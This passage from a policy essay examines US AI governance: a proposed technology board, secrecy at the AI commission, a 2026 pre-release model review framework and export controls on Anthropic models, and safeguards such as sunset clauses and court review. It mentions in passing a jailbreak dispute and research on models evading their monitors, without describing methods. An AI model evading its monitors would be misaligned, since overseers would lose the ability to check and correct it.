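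Openness does not seem to have changed the commission's main conclusions. The final report recommended risk assessments and an independent auditor for government AI systems. But it proposed none of the binding limits on AI that EPIC wanted, and it did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons.

The reasons EPIC won matter more for a technology board. The open-meetings law exempts committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The commissioners were temporary and had other jobs, so the exemption did not apply. Units inside the White House are also exempt from the records law unless they have substantial independent authority, and an appeals court ruled in 1996 that the National Security Council lacked it.

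The open-meetings law probably wouldn't apply to Triolo and Qian's board if all its American members were permanent officials. The records law probably wouldn't apply either if the board sat in the White House and left the departments' authority alone, as Triolo and Qian propose. The modest powers that make the board sound harmless would therefore also make its work easier to keep secret.

### Who advised, and what they owned

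The commission's 15 members included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, the head of Google Cloud AI and the director of Microsoft's research laboratories. These companies all stood to gain if the government spent more on AI and computing.

Eric Schmidt, the chairman and a former chief executive of Google, attracted the most criticism. According to a CNBC investigation republished by Newsio (2022), he made several direct investments in AI start-ups while he led the commission. One critic called this "absolutely a conflict of interest", but CNBC found no indication that he had broken the law or any ethics rule. Congress had wanted industry members on the commission, and a panel without them would have known less about AI.

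The public could not check whether Schmidt's holdings influenced the commission's advice. He had filed a 38-page financial disclosure, far longer than those of his colleagues, and the government withheld all of it, according to EPIC.

The commission closed in October 2021, after Congress had extended it by one year, but its leaders kept their influence. Schmidt, his vice chairman Robert Work and the executive director Ylli Bajraktari then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project with money from a Schmidt fund. The new group could continue the commission's work, including its campaign for a technology council, without having to open its meetings or records to the public.

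The group has also used NSC-68 as a model for technology strategy. The 1950 paper called for a large American military build-up, and the government kept it secret until 1975. Truman hesitated over the cost until the Korean War began that June, after which US military spending more than tripled. Dean Acheson, his secretary of state, later admitted that the paper was meant to bludgeon top officials into a decision. In securitisation terms, the audience that had to accept the threat was inside the government. A technology strategy written in the same way might win money for research, but it would be a poor start for a board meant to calm a rival.

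### What the US government did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told officials to design a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, would use classified tests to decide which models were covered.

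The order ruled out any mandatory licence for new models. It also gave companies no new rights that they could enforce in court.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model released three days earlier. RUSI reports that the letter barred every foreign national from using them, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off all customers' access to both models. The dispute was partly about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Customers regained access on 1 July.

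At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The government approved a broad release by 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Although the delays were short and the dangers may have been real, a company planning its next release could not know what would trigger another letter. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the result as case-by-case intervention without clear rules, and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* connected the order to a wider habit of bypassing ordinary rulemaking. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the liberal Center for American Progress both concluded that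 a voluntary programme had become a licensing system in practice.

OpenAI's reasons are less certain. The Center for American Progress thinks the company complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have shared some of the government's concerns.

Officials finished the framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Only the companies taking part would see the details, according to an article published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. The institute has long opposed what it calls an AI arms race, in which governments support the largest AI companies to beat China. It argues that such policies let those companies present their interests as the nation's, and so gain public money and avoid regulation.

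The secret framework partly supports this criticism. RUSI points out that early cooperation with the government could give a company an advantage over competitors and help it win contracts. But Anthropic's experience shows that the government can also coerce the largest companies, so the security state does not simply serve them. A company that negotiates alone with officials may still lose its product soon after gaining a privilege.

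Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the AI pre-release review framework in August and then went to court (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) says they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October officials withheld all 30 further records they had found, which totalled 60 pages and included the seven-page framework itself (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

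In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This secrecy also makes it harder to reassure China. American officials are supposed to discuss the testing of advanced models with their Chinese counterparts, but they cannot say much about a threshold they refuse to disclose to the American public.

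### Would a board with legal limits do better?

Supporters of a board can reply that the government did all this without one. A Commerce Secretary withdrew two models by letter, and nobody outside the government has seen a full explanation. A board may therefore add rules to a security state that would exist anyway. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but that the administration created an arbitrary system that acted only after release.

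A board set up by law could be less arbitrary. Congress might let the board recommend that the government suspend a model for 30 days, require the board to publish its reasons, and let the company appeal to a judge. The European Union's AI Office is a partial example. It can demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, but its powers are publicly defined in the EU's AI Act.

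The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule the decision. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether officials were responding to a dangerous flaw or punishing a company that had been fighting the Defense Department since February.

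Court review would need a change in the law, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual lawsuits in which a company asks a judge to overturn an arbitrary decision. A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution, but that is harder to prove. McFadden also dismissed some of EPIC's claims because the AI commission could not make binding decisions. If a board only gave advice, a company would probably have to sue the department that acted on it.

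This reply makes a convincing case for a law but a weaker one for a board. Congress could require the Commerce Department to publish its reasons and submit to court review without creating a new institution. A board could add a permanent staff able to question the department's technical claims, and a single place to record decisions. Triolo and Qian propose neither a founding law nor court review. Their board would leave existing agencies' authority intact, so it could not have stopped Lutnick's letter.

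Their choice of leader would not guarantee openness either. They suggest the Treasury Secretary as the board's political head, but in his order, Trump told the Treasury Secretary and two other officials to design the framework.

A board could also add another layer of approval. Suppose three agencies must each approve a model, and each independently approves 90% of the models it reviews. About 73% of models will get through. Adding the board as a fourth reviewer with the same approval rate would lower that to 66%, while having it replace the other three would raise it to 90%. Triolo and Qian could answer that their board would coordinate the agencies and not approve anything itself. But agencies might start waiting for its opinion, as departments learned to wait for the National Security Council's staff. A law could prevent this by setting a deadline after which a release goes ahead unless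 an agency gives written reasons to stop it.

### What each safeguard would prevent

A sunset clause, which ends a law or body on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, would make it harder for a temporary arrangement to become permanent. This worked for the AI commission but worked badly for export controls, whose underlying law expired in August 2001. Presidents kept the rules in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a new law 17 years later. A sunset clause for a technology board would have to end the board's restrictions as well as its charter, and forbid the president to continue those restrictions by declaring an emergency.

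Public reporting would prevent officials from applying a standard that nobody else knows exists. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) called for public answers about the framework soon after officials finished it. Protect Democracy later narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies joining a related cybersecurity programme, the list of trusted partners and the legal authority for both schemes. Officials may have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but naming the legal authority seems unlikely to help a hacker. A board could also report how many models it had reviewed, how long each release waited and which companies had early access. Someone outside the board would have to check what it left out, because the reports could otherwise contain little information.

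Conflict-of-interest rules would stop advisers from profiting from their own advice. If an adviser owned 2% of a $500 million start-up, a policy that raised its value by 10% would make the adviser $1 million richer. The adviser could sell the shares or take no part in that decision, and public disclosure would let others check. These rules would help little if every adviser came from the same industry. Cloud-computing executives could sell all their shares and still agree that the country needs more cloud computing. The board would also need members with no stake in the industry, such as university scientists and civil liberties specialists.

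Civilian leadership would make officials less likely to judge what counts as dangerous by military needs alone. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting others. Congress could give the decision to a civilian science agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and let the intelligence agencies advise. But a civilian title is weak protection by itself. Lutnick is a civilian, and so were the national security advisers who expanded the power of their post. Civilian leaders would still have to explain their decisions to Congress and the courts.

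Protecting basic research would keep the first step of securitisation from spreading across the universities. The United States has had such a rule since 1985, when President Reagan directed that the results of federally funded basic research in science and engineering should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government was to classify the work, so researchers would know whether it was restricted. A technology board could adopt the same rule and be required to show a specific danger before restricting a paper or a collaboration.

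The 1985 rule was written for universities and public laboratories, but private companies now do much of the most advanced AI research. A new version would have to cover work that companies choose to publish. Safety research would be the hardest case, because a paper on how a model evades its monitors helps both people who want to build better monitors and people who want to defeat them.
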